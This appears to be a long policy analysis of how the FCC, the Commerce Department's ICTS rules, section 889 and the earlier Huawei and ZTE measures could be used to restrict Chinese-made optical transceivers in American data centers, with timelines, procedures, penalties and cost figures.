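The 2025 order barred changes to covered equipment, including minor changes that normally need no filing. Once the FCC listed foreign-made drones, their manufacturers could no longer lawfully issue security patches for approved models, including drones already in use.

The FCC's engineering office fixed this with waivers. It took 30 days to issue the drone waiver but issued the router waiver on the day of the listing. In May 2026 it extended both to January 1, 2029, and expanded them to cover software updates that worsen a device's reported radio performance and normally require a filing. Because of unavoidable parts shortages, it has also allowed limited hardware changes to home routers under one-year waivers, which it granted to AT&T in May and to the cable industry's trade group and the manufacturer Sercomm in June.

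A software waiver for transceivers would let Chinese manufacturers patch flaws that an attacker might exploit, but it would also let them supply new firmware for modules in American data centers. Operators normally decide whether to install the firmware, which reduces the risk, though few could find a well-hidden timer in it. The FCC has asked whether continued updates have security drawbacks.

The FCC has also proposed to make the permission permanent, but the draft rules conflict. One provision in its *Erratum* (2026), published in August to correct the proposals, would allow updates only for equipment in producer-based entries, which would exclude the drones and routers that the waivers were meant to help. A parallel provision has no such limit. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the FCC would need to fix it before transceiver makers could rely on the rule.

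Since October, companies named on the List have needed full certification for any change to their equipment, even equipment that the List does not cover. This requirement does not apply to companies whose products are covered only because of where they are made.

### One model before and after a listing

Suppose Innolight makes a 1.6T module in Thailand, an American distributor issues an SDoC for it in November 2026, and the FCC lists all foreign-produced optical transceivers in January 2027. The distributor can continue importing and selling identical modules in any quantity, and should keep the test records showing that the model predates the listing.

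In March Innolight finds a bug that makes the module misreport its temperature. If the FCC has issued a waiver for SDoC modules like the one for routers, Innolight can release a patch. An update that added a new function would be harder to defend, because the waivers are for updates that prevent harm to users.

That summer Innolight wants to switch to a cheaper laser. The switch would require a new SDoC, which the listing blocks, and Innolight is unlikely to get a hardware waiver just to save money. Innolight could instead move production to Texas and use enough American components to pass the domestic-content test. The module would then fall outside the listing, but the distributor would still need a new SDoC.

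In early 2028 the FCC proposes to stop imports and sales of older models, and the ban takes effect a few months later. A cloud company can keep using its installed modules and any spares it has already bought. It cannot buy more from the distributor, which can now sell its remaining stock in the United States only to the federal government. The cloud company probably cannot resell its used modules either, because the FCC's definition of marketing includes any sale. Once its spares run out, it will have to replace failed modules with another supplier's. Standard module formats make this easier than replacing a whole Huawei network.

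If the List had named Innolight in January 2027, the distributor could still have sold the original model. But the temperature patch would have needed a different waiver, because the existing waivers apply to products listed by place of production. Moving production to Texas would not have helped, since Innolight would still have been the producer.

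## The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules

The FCC acts mainly by withholding equipment authorization, which doesn't fully cover Chinese modules that arrive inside a switch or Chinese firmware on American hardware. The Commerce Department has wider power and can forbid companies in the United States to buy, import, install or use technology from firms tied to China, whether or not the product needs FCC approval. Commerce was preparing restrictions on Chinese data-center equipment until the Trump administration shelved them.

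### Executive Order 13873

The Commerce Department's power to make these rules comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on May 15, 2019. The order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Trump declared one over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in information technology. Presidents have renewed it each year, most recently in a notice dated May 11, 2026.

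The order, printed in the Federal Register (2019), does not ban any product by itself. A transaction becomes illegal once the secretary of commerce, after consulting other agencies, finds both a link to a foreign adversary and a risk. The link exists if a person under the adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. The risk can take any of three forms:

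- (A) an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States;
- (B) an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- (C) an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or to the security and safety of US persons.

"Transaction" has a very wide meaning here. It includes acquiring, importing, installing and using a product, and an existing contract is no defense.

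Commerce applies the order through 15 CFR part 791, known as the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. It issued a first version in January 2021, and the final version took effect on February 4, 2025. As of February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, the listed foreign adversaries were China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

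Optical transceivers fit these rules much more easily than they fit the FCC's. The definition of covered technology includes products that communicate data by "electromagnetic, magnetic, and photonic" means, so it covers devices that use light. The scope provisions list routers, modems and "any other networking devices", and separately mention artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure. Squire Patton Boggs' *ICTS Covered Transaction* sets out an earlier, longer version of the list, which named optical transport systems as an example of core networking. Commerce has since replaced the detailed list with general headings, but these are broad enough to include the same equipment.

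The rules also define which companies count as Chinese, whereas the FCC would have to write its own definition. A company counts if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China or is organized under Chinese law. It also counts if Chinese persons control it from anywhere, even through a "dominant minority" of the votes. The rules would therefore cover Innolight's factories in Southeast Asia. They would also cover an American company's Chinese-registered subsidiary, which matters because some of Coherent's factories are in China.

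Commerce also treats technology as adversary-supplied if a company linked to a foreign adversary repairs, updates or services it, according to the purpose section in the eCFR. A module built in Texas could fall under the rules because a Chinese contractor maintained its firmware. Read literally, the test includes individual Chinese citizens who are not also US citizens or permanent residents. Officials writing a transceiver rule would need to decide whether one such engineer's work on a design was enough to bring a device under it.

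### How Commerce reviews a case

The secretary of commerce can open a review on the department's own initiative or after a referral from another agency. The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) describes the procedure that follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Commerce investigates and writes an assessment | No deadline |
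| Other agencies comment on the assessment | 21 days |
| Agencies receive notice of a proposed Initial Determination | At least 21 days before Commerce notifies the company |
| The company responds to the Initial Determination | 30 days, plus up to 30 more for good cause |
| Agencies agree or object to the proposed Final Determination | 14 days |
| Commerce issues the Final Determination | Within 180 days of serving the initial one, unless the secretary extends the period |

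The consultation and response periods add up to 86 days if each runs its full length without an extension. The investigation takes additional time and can last for years. The secretary can depart from the procedure if following all of it would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security, but that case would be hard to make for modules that have been in American data centers for years without a known attack.

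At the end of a review, Commerce can prohibit the transaction, clear it, or allow it with conditions. A company can offer to reorganize, remove the adversary's control, or accept an outside compliance monitor. The company has no right to see the government's evidence, classified or not. However, the Initial Determination must give an unclassified account of the facts behind it, which is more than a transceiver maker would get before a Covered List entry.

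The penalties are much heavier than the FCC's. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A cloud company that bought $50 million of prohibited modules could owe $100 million, far more than the FCC sought from the doorbell camera maker Eken.

### Kaspersky, a ruling on one company

Commerce has used this procedure most prominently against Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company whose software had run on American systems for many years. In June 2024 the department announced a broad prohibition on its products, as Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) recounts. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales on July 20 and stop supplying updates on September 29, about 100 days after the announcement. People could keep using the software without penalty, but antivirus software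 soon becomes useless without updates, so its removal resulted mainly from the ban on updates.

A ruling on Innolight could follow the same pattern, but the phase-out would achieve less because a transceiver can run for years without new firmware. If Commerce let operators keep their modules, any shutdown timer already hidden in them would stay there. Commerce could instead use its power over "use" to order the modules removed, but that would be closer to the Huawei removal program, with a much larger installed base.

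The evidence against Chinese transceivers would also be weaker than the evidence against Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects and regularly contacts its maker's servers, so officials could explain how the Russian government might exploit Kaspersky without pointing to a past attack. A transceiver has no comparable access and normally no connection to its maker. Commerce would also need a separate ruling for Eoptolink and every other Chinese supplier, unless it treated them all as one class.

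### Connected vehicles, a rule for a whole class

A class rule applies to one kind of technology from every company with the forbidden link. In July 2026, the eCFR's *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations* contained only one class rule, which covered connected vehicles. Commerce published its first notice on March 1, 2024 and a full proposal on September 26, according to the docket listed with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. It published the final rule on January 16, 2025, ten and a half months after the first notice. That was quick for a rule affecting an entire industry, but far slower than a Covered List entry.

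The rule bans passenger vehicles from using hardware that connects a car to outside networks, or software that runs those connections or drives the car, if the technology has a Chinese or Russian link. To give the industry time to adapt, Commerce set the software ban to start with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029 for parts that have no model year. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

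Companies show compliance by filing a Declaration of Conformity with Commerce. Unlike the FCC's similarly named Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), it goes to the government and concerns who supplied the hardware and software. The rules also cover general and specific authorizations, advisory opinions, appeals and third-party verification, according to the section headings in Counsel Stack's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*.

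A general authorization lets a company proceed without asking Commerce first. One covers manufacturers that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year, and others cover uses such as testing. A company that does not qualify can apply for a specific authorization, and Commerce decides each application individually. A similar system would suit transceivers. A general authorization could cover universities and small buyers, and the largest cloud companies could apply for more time if they had no other supplier.

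### The measures shelved in February 2026

Commerce has issued no new class rule since the vehicle rule, although many more seemed likely at first. In 2024 the ICTS office, part of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, listed 16 technology areas that it wanted to regulate. In his trade policy memorandum of January 20, 2025, Trump also told the secretary to consider extending the controls to more connected products. For three of the four products below, the FCC has acted instead or is preparing to.

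| Product | What Commerce had planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | A rule, after a first notice in January 2025 | The administration halted it; the FCC listed foreign-made drones in December 2025 |
| TP-Link routers | A ban on US sales | On hold by February 2026; the FCC listed all foreign-made consumer routers in March |
| Electric trucks and buses | A ban on US sales of Chinese models | On hold by February 2026; no FCC listing |
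| Data-center equipment | Restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment | Shelved by February 2026; the FCC was drafting a transceiver measure by August |

Even before the pause, TP-Link had suggested ways to meet Commerce's security concerns, and two sources told Reuters that this opened the way to a less restrictive rule. The company, which is based in California and separated from a Chinese firm in 2024, denies that it is under foreign control or poses a security risk.

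Little is public about the data-center measure. According to Law360, the ICTS office gave notice in the fall of 2024 that it intended to regulate cloud computing and data-center products and services. Morgan Lewis found an entry in Commerce's spring 2025 agenda for a rule on "Networking Equipment and Services in Data Centers", a title that would naturally include transceivers, switches and routers. This is probably the measure that Reuters later described as restrictions on sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, but neither the agenda entry nor the Reuters description names a product or a manufacturer. Two of Reuters's sources said officials had designed the whole group of measures to stop Beijing from obtaining sensitive data and from getting into a position to sabotage critical infrastructure.

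On February 12, 2026, Reuters reported the decision to shelve these measures, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in April. The full Reuters story, carried in The Standard, does not name the official who made the final decision. It cites two people who said Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler delayed the measures during much of 2025 by insisting on support from the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also reports that after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in October, leadership told staff in the ICTS office to "focus on Iran and Russia".

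The truce seems to have mattered a great deal, but it cannot explain the earlier delays. Kessler may have doubted the measures or just wanted political cover. Neither Kessler nor Commerce responded to Reuters about this account. The department defended its record in general terms, saying it was actively using its authorities against risks from foreign technology and would continue to do so.

Former Trump officials were among the critics. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first term, called it ironic to let Beijing gain new leverage over data centers while Washington was trying to escape China's hold on rare earths. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". That description fits power, cooling and server-management systems better than it fits transceivers.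 Democratic lawmakers accused the White House of sidelining security officials to avoid a confrontation with China.

Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, thought the pause was predictable. China had made clear that it saw an end to new technology restrictions as part of stabilizing relations, and it could respond to any new restrictions by limiting rare-earth exports. Cutler said this leverage "ties the president's hands".

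### The ICTS office since the pause

In January 2026 Commerce removed the head of the ICTS office. Reuters's sources said the replacement would be Katelyn Christ, a political appointee who had worked there before and whom the 2024 rule lists as its contact. One source thought Christ might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened after the summit.

That had not happened by late summer. In August, Law360 found that the office had imposed no new restrictions since Trump returned to the White House, although it was still carrying out the vehicle rule. Goel and colleagues noted that officials had excluded connected vehicles from the FCC's robot entry to keep the two regimes separate.

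Commerce does not appear to have issued a data-center equipment rule since then. In October, WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) summarized the growing federal requirements on data centers, including foreign investment reviews, the Justice Department's data security program and export controls. It advised developers to trace the origins of their network equipment and its firmware as a precaution, not because a Commerce rule required it.

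Commerce did issue a data-center rule on November 15, but it concerns exports and does not restrict what an American data center may buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced American chips, including through data centers in third countries. The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If that reflects how Commerce now works, reviving the equipment measure would depend more on the White House than on the ICTS office.

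### What a transceiver rule could cover

The table compares a hypothetical Commerce rule that used the department's full powers with an FCC listing of all foreign-made optical transceivers. The Commerce rule would prohibit the purchase, import, installation and use in American data centers of any optical transceiver with a Chinese link, including its firmware. The comparison assumes that the Commerce rule's phase-in period has ended and that the FCC has not yet restricted older models.

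| Module | Commerce rule naming China | FCC place-of-production listing |
|---|---|---|
| New Innolight model made in Southeast Asia | Prohibited | Blocked |
| New Coherent model made in Southeast Asia | Allowed | Blocked without an exemption |
| New Coherent model made by a Chinese subsidiary | Prohibited | Blocked without an exemption |
| Innolight model already on sale | Prohibited | Allowed |
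| New Innolight model inside an American switch | Prohibited | Uncertain |
| New Innolight model that a cloud company imports for itself | Prohibited | Probably blocked |
| American-made module with firmware from a Chinese company | Prohibited | Allowed if it passes the domestic-content test |

The Commerce rule would be stricter than the FCC's regulations on Chinese supply and easier on everyone else. The companies meant to replace Innolight could launch new models made outside China without waiting for a Conditional Approval, as long as they kept Chinese-linked firms out of design and firmware support. The rule would also close the gaps that the FCC's regulations leave for preinstalled modules and subassemblies.

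A Commerce rule would also affect current models, which an FCC listing initially leaves on sale, so the phase-in would be crucial. If the cutoff came too soon, the industry's warnings about stalled construction would be much more credible. The vehicle rule allowed about four years before its first hardware deadline. A similar period for transceivers would run into 2031, well after 3.2T modules arrive.

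Officials could not simply copy the vehicle rule's order of software first and hardware later. A carmaker can switch software suppliers and keep the same car, but a transceiver's manufacturer normally writes its firmware, so a ban on Chinese firmware would amount to a ban on most Chinese modules.

Commerce could impose conditions instead of a ban. The order lets the secretary allow a whole class of transactions if the parties reduce the risk. For transceivers, Commerce could require operators to encrypt every link, install only firmware that an independent laboratory had examined, and keep enough spare modules from a non-Chinese supplier to recover from a mass failure. These conditions would deal with most of the plausible attacks at a fraction of the cost of a ban. They would do much less to reduce dependence on Chinese factories, so they would not satisfy officials who mainly want to move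 production out of China.

### Evidence, time and diplomacy

Commerce would have to build a fuller case than the FCC needs. In a case review, the secretary may weigh the product's technical capabilities and market share, the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood, and whether other measures could reduce the risk. The rules do not require the secretary to weigh every factor, but a class rule issued without considering the last two would look careless. Those two are also harder to argue for transceivers, because the public evidence is thin and operators already have defenses.

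The legal test is favorable to a ban. A timer that switches off thousands of lasers easily counts as "sabotage", so the Secure Networks Act's problem of whether the disruption is "remote" doesn't arise. Commerce could also argue that the effects on the digital economy would be catastrophic if the modules failed together. Dependence on Chinese supply is harder to fit under the first two risks, but the third is broad enough to include it.

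The data-center rule could take less time than the vehicle rule did. The spring 2025 agenda described it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. Officials had also been working on the subject since 2024, so they may already have much of the evidence. They would still have to consult the other agencies, but the National Security Council can speed this up. Goel and colleagues note that it can convene a policy committee and take a dispute up to cabinet level when it needs a quick decision.

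Trade diplomacy is the most serious obstacle, and the events of early 2026 suggest why it affected Commerce more than the FCC. Both routes depend on the White House, yet the administration put the TP-Link ban on hold in February, while the FCC listed consumer routers from every foreign country in March, when Trump's trip to Beijing was still planned for April. The wording may have made the difference, since a Chinese diplomat would find it easier to overlook a measure that also covers Taiwan and Germany than one that names China. Mayer Brown (2026) observed that neither the FCC's drone notice nor the determination behind it mentions "foreign adversaries" or "countries of concern" when describing the risk. Commerce cannot avoid such terms, because it can act only where the secretary finds a link to a foreign adversary.

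This is an inference from timing, and there are other explanations. Practitioners have speculated that the ICTS office was too slow and careful for the administration's taste, according to Law360, and the office had just lost its leader. Law360 suggests that the administration might return to Commerce, which has clearer authority, if companies won cases against the FCC. A House committee investigating Chinese telecom companies concluded in August that FCC rules alone could not stop the threats it had found.

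### How a Commerce finding can trigger an FCC listing

The two routes can also work together, because a Commerce determination under Executive Order 13873 is one of the findings that can put equipment on the Covered List. Kaspersky's second entry was added this way, a month after Commerce's ruling.

The vehicle rule has not had the same effect. In May 2025 the FCC asked for public comment on Commerce's findings about connected vehicles and proposed listing some of the hardware and software. By August 2026 it had listed four other product categories but not connected-vehicle hardware or software. This seems inconsistent with the FCC's position that it has no discretion once it receives a valid determination. The FCC may be hesitating because Commerce wrote the rule around supply chains and model years, so the FCC would have to work out which products counted as communications equipment and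 when their listing should begin.

A transceiver determination could avoid that problem if officials wrote it to satisfy both laws. Commerce should base its finding at least partly on risk (C), because that wording closely matches the risk test in the Secure Networks Act. If Commerce found only an "undue" sabotage risk, challengers could argue that it had not found the "unacceptable" risk that the Act requires. Commerce should also define the modules precisely in the determination and explain how broadband networks use them.

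The resulting FCC entry could cover transceivers from Chinese-linked companies, wherever they are made, without covering those from allied suppliers. But Commerce's test for a Chinese link would have to work within the FCC's authorization system, where most transceiver makers file nothing. If the entry named no companies, each supplier using an SDoC would have to decide for itself whether its ownership made it Chinese-linked. Commerce could solve this by naming the main manufacturers in its determination, which would also trigger the FCC's component rule.

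## The Huawei and ZTE restrictions

The United States has gone furthest against Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom network equipment. Between 2018 and 2022 it took seven legal steps against one or both companies, but only the last kept their new products off the general American market.

| Date | Legal act | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Commerce's denial order against ZTE | Supply of US goods and technology to ZTE | ZTE's sales in the United States |
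| August 2018 | Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | Federal purchases of the equipment, then federal contracts with companies that use it | Purchases by companies outside federal contracting |
| May 2019 | Huawei's addition to the Entity List | Unlicensed exports of US goods and technology to Huawei | Huawei's US sales, and most foreign-made chips |
| November 2019 to June 2020 | FCC subsidy bar | Use of one large federal fund to buy or maintain the equipment | Purchases with a carrier's own money |
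| May to August 2020 | Commerce's rules on foreign-made chips | Chips made abroad for Huawei with US technology | Huawei's US sales |
| March 2021 | First Covered List entries | Use of other FCC-run subsidies for the equipment | New approvals, imports and private sales |
| November 2022 | FCC bar on new authorizations | Imports and sales of new models | Models approved earlier, until July 2026 |

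### Why export controls are no model for an import ban

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion. Commerce also imposed a suspended seven-year denial order that, if activated, would bar anyone from supplying ZTE with goods or technology covered by US export rules. Commerce activated the order in April 2018 because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, who had received their full bonuses. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

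President Trump, then in trade talks with China, said he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its leadership and accepted ten years of oversight by a compliance team chosen by Commerce. Commerce lifted the order in July. The Senate voted to restore the penalties through the annual defense bill, but House and Senate negotiators dropped that provision and kept restrictions on federal purchasing, which became section 889.

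On May 15, 2019, the day Trump signed Executive Order 13873, Commerce announced that it was adding Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive US goods and technology without a license. Temporary licenses let American carriers keep getting support for their existing Huawei networks until August 2020. Huawei could also still have its own chip designs made in Taiwan, but Commerce cut off that supply in two steps in 2020 by requiring licenses for foreign-made chips produced with American software or equipment. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, though the company later obtained advanced chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

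The export controls on Huawei and ZTE did not stop their products from entering the United States. Export controls govern what leaves the country and, under the 2020 rules, some foreign goods made with American technology. In the summer of 2019, an American carrier could still lawfully buy a Huawei base station with its own money. ZTE phones also remained legal to sell while ZTE could not buy the chips to make more.

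The Entity List is the wrong tool for controlling what goes into American data centers. If Commerce put Innolight on the list, the data centers could still buy its modules. But unless Commerce licensed the sales, Innolight would lose its American signal-processing chips and lasers, and would soon have far fewer high-end modules to sell. The shortage would affect both existing and new models, and customers in every country. The listing could cut American supply faster than the reported FCC draft would, and American component makers could lose one of their largest customers.

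### How section 889 works

In August 2018 Congress passed section 889, which contains two bans. The first, in force since August 13, 2019, forbids federal agencies to buy equipment, systems or services that use covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" or as "critical technology" in a system. The second took effect a year later and forbids agencies to contract with a company that itself uses such equipment, systems or services.

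The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, puts both bans in a standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021). The clause defines a component as substantial or essential if the product or service that contains it could not work properly without it. The second ban applies whether or not the company uses the equipment for federal work, so a construction firm with Huawei switches in its head office could lose a contract to repair an army barracks.

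Both bans apply to Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, the five companies that the FCC later put on its first Covered List. For Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, the bans cover only certain uses of their equipment, and the FCC's list has the same limits. The secretary of defense can add another company, in consultation with the director of national intelligence or the director of the FBI, if the secretary reasonably believes that the Chinese government owns it, controls it or is otherwise connected to it.

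The second ban has several limits, which the agencies explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020):

- It binds only the prime contractor, because an agency does not enter into a contract with subcontractors. The first ban does pass down to subcontractors.
- A company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses. It has to check information it already possesses, but it does not need an audit.
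- Agency heads could grant one-time waivers that lasted no later than August 13, 2022. An applicant had to disclose all its covered equipment and submit a plan to phase it out.
- The director of national intelligence can also grant waivers, and the law sets no expiry date for those.

A contractor that discovers covered equipment while performing a contract must report it within one business day. The agencies considered extending the second ban to a contractor's American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, but the clause in force in March 2026 did not include them.

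The agencies expected the second ban to cost contractors at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion a year afterward. Nearly all of the first-year figure was for paperwork, assuming that about 103,000 contractors would each make 378 declarations a year and spend three hours on each one. The agencies planned to replace most of these with one annual declaration, so the paperwork estimate was probably too high. But the total included nothing for replacing equipment, because the agencies had no data to estimate that cost. They published the rule 30 days before it took effect and accepted comments until a month after it took effect.

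### What a similar clause would mean for cloud companies

If Congress passed the same two bans for Innolight's transceivers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could manage the first. They already run separate data center regions for government customers, so they could fit those regions with other suppliers' modules and leave their commercial data centers unchanged.

The second ban would also cover the commercial data centers. A network link cannot function without a module, so a single cluster wired with Innolight modules could disqualify its operator from federal contracts. The operator would have to remove the modules it already had, which an FCC listing would not require. Placing the federal contracts in a separate subsidiary would help only if that subsidiary really ran its own data centers, because the ban also covers a contractor's use of another company's service.

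The largest cloud companies would have to consider their customers' federal contracts as well as their own. They might be willing to give up their own. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years, and the biggest cloud companies each spend far more than that on data centers in a single year. But an engineering firm that rents servers from a cloud company uses a service that depends on the modules, so if the firm has a federal contract, it would face the ban as well. Internet service was treated with similar strictness in the 2020 Federal Register notice, under which the government could not contract with a company whose provider relied on covered equipment for its backhaul (the links between local networks and the core network), unless the company had a waiver.

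This would give the government leverage over any cloud company that sells to federal contractors. That leverage would be weaker in practice, because a contractor has to search only its own records, and few would know whose modules their cloud company uses until the company or the government told them.

The Pentagon could try this without a new law, by finding that Innolight is connected to the Chinese government. The same finding could support a Covered List entry. But section 889 exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect user data or permit visibility into the data it handles. A transceiver does not route traffic and normally cannot inspect it, so Innolight would have a good argument that its modules are exempt. Section 889 has no catch-all like capability C in the Secure Networks Act. To write a version that covers transceivers, Congress would have to name them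 or drop the exemption.

Timing would also be a problem. Contractors had two years between the passage of section 889 and the start of the second ban, but equipment vendors think even a rushed effort to replace Chinese transceivers would take two to three years.

### From subsidies to sales

The FCC first acted in November 2019, when it barred carriers from spending Universal Service Fund support on equipment or services from companies that threaten national security. It confirmed Huawei and ZTE as such companies in June 2020. The fund pays out more than $8 billion a year, much of it for service in rural areas. The bar covered maintaining, improving and modifying equipment as well as buying it, so it made existing Huawei networks harder to keep running and to expand.

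The bar affected the carriers that had bought Huawei equipment because many of them depended on the fund. It did not restrict carriers that could pay for equipment without the fund. A cloud company building a private data center does not draw on the fund at all, so a similar bar would not work against transceivers.

The March 2021 Covered List entries extended the ban on subsidies to other FCC programs but did not restrict private sales. The FCC ended approvals of new models in November 2022, four and a half years after the ZTE denial order. Older models stayed on sale for more than three more years, until the agency moved against them in the summer of 2026 (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover legacy*). The transceiver draft would start by ending approvals of new models, a step the FCC did not take against Huawei until 2022.

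### Paying carriers to remove the equipment

These steps left existing equipment in carriers' networks. In the Secure Networks Act, Congress set up a program, usually called "rip and replace", that pays smaller carriers to remove, destroy and replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment.

The cost of reimbursing carriers grew quickly. Congress authorized $1 billion in March 2020. That September, the FCC estimated the cost for subsidized carriers at about $1.8 billion, and in December Congress provided $1.9 billion, including $1.895 billion for reimbursements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also raised the eligibility limit from 2 million customers to 10 million. By the time applications closed in early 2022, carriers had requested about $5.6 billion. The FCC approved $4.98 billion, leaving the program with well under half the money it needed. Some of the increase came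 from the wider eligibility rather than from underestimating the cost.

The FCC gave carriers with 2 million or fewer customers 39.5% of their approved costs and gave larger carriers nothing. Many carriers could not finish replacing their equipment with that money. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the smaller carriers got their full allocations in April 2025, almost three years after the FCC had approved their applications. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026) reports that the FCC has since repaid the loan in full from a June spectrum auction that raised $3.57 billion.

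The latest count for the whole program is in the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), sent to Congress on June 15.

| Measure | Status in the June 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Approved cost estimates | $4.98 billion |
| Claims approved for payment by May 29 | $1.49 billion |
| Smaller carriers' applications | 126 |
| Applications with all removal and replacement certified complete | 53 (42%) |
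| Applications that had also finished the closing paperwork | 12 |

The 126 applications came from at most 105 carriers, because one company, Viaero Wireless, filed 22 of them. Full funding clearly helped, because only 13 projects were complete in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Level 3, a larger carrier that the FCC had turned away for lack of money, received about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

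Most of the smaller carriers had a deadline of May 8, 2026. A week earlier, the FCC gave 26 companies more time. Most of the unfinished projects then had until November 8. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026), a notice of September 3, extended one carrier's deadline to March 2027. The agency's next report to Congress is due in mid-December.

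About 35% of the 80 carriers' updates in the latest round reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% reported labor shortages, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or site access. Individual cases, many of them in an FCC (2026) order dated May 1, show how much work a radio network involves. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers. Gogo, which provides internet service on aircraft, could not run its old and new networks at the same time and needed flight tests and approval from aviation regulators before switching. A carrier in northern Wisconsin lost its crew for five towers whose owner admits only workers it has certified.

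The AI boom is slowing the removal of Huawei equipment. Viaero, a carrier, told the FCC that it was competing with data centers for the power distribution units it needed. Another carrier, NfinityLink, faced a wait of up to 12 months for core network equipment because of data center construction.

Checking the work has also been difficult. The FCC proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors in. A Utah carrier agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Both sums are small for a program of this size, but the Utah case shows that a carrier paid to remove equipment may not be able to prove what happened to it.

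### Is it cheaper to act early?

China hawks in the administration want to act on transceivers before they become as embedded as Huawei's equipment did. The removal program supports the general case for acting early. The House Intelligence Committee warned American companies against Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and a ban then would have deprived rural carriers of a cheap supplier. Acting years later cost nearly $5 billion. More than six years after Congress passed the Act, most projects were unfinished at the last count.

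Cignal AI estimates that all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in American networks cost about $150 million. If that is right, removal costs more than 30 times what the equipment did. The two figures probably cover different things, since the program also pays for replacing ZTE equipment, for labor and sometimes for new towers. Still, a carrier that replaces its radios usually has to rebuild much of the network around them while customers keep using it.

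Transceivers do not create that kind of cost, because a technician can swap one for another maker's module of the same format in minutes, without a tower crew, a permit or good weather. Of the four main causes of delay in the removal program, only the shortage of replacements would matter much. Operators also retire modules when they move to faster ones, so most of the Chinese modules now in use would disappear over several years if nobody bought more.

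Waiting is expensive because of the volume of equipment being sold. At its rate in the first quarter of 2026, Innolight sells about $5.2 billion of datacom components worldwide every six months, more than the approved cost of the entire removal program. Only part of that equipment goes to the United States, but American data centers are adding Chinese modules much faster than rural carriers ever added Huawei radios. Each year of delay also gives Innolight more factories and experience than its rivals.

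The argument for acting early is therefore fairly good, but it supports a different measure from the reported ban on new models. Under that ban, cloud companies could keep buying current Chinese modules in any quantity, so dependence could keep growing until the next generation arrived. To prevent that, officials would have to either limit current models too, which would cause the shortages the industry fears, or help other suppliers expand first.

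### How closely transceivers match the Huawei case

The government could cite a record of conduct against Huawei and ZTE. ZTE had pleaded guilty to export crimes, federal prosecutors had charged Huawei with fraud and sanctions violations, and Congress had investigated both. Officials have published nothing comparable about Innolight or Eoptolink. A ban on a whole category of devices does not require evidence about any one company, but it also covers companies in allied countries that nobody has accused of anything. Nokia and Ericsson needed no exemptions from the earlier restrictions because those targeted particular companies.

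The buyers differ even more. Huawei's American customers were mostly small rural carriers that had chosen it for its price. Some would have had to shut down parts of their networks without help, so Congress paid them. Similar payments to Amazon or Google would be hard to justify, and the existing program could not make them because it covers only Huawei and ZTE equipment that smaller carriers had obtained by mid-2020. The largest technology companies can afford new modules. They also have far more influence in Washington than rural carriers did, and can argue that a ban would slow an industry in which the administration badly wants the US to lead.

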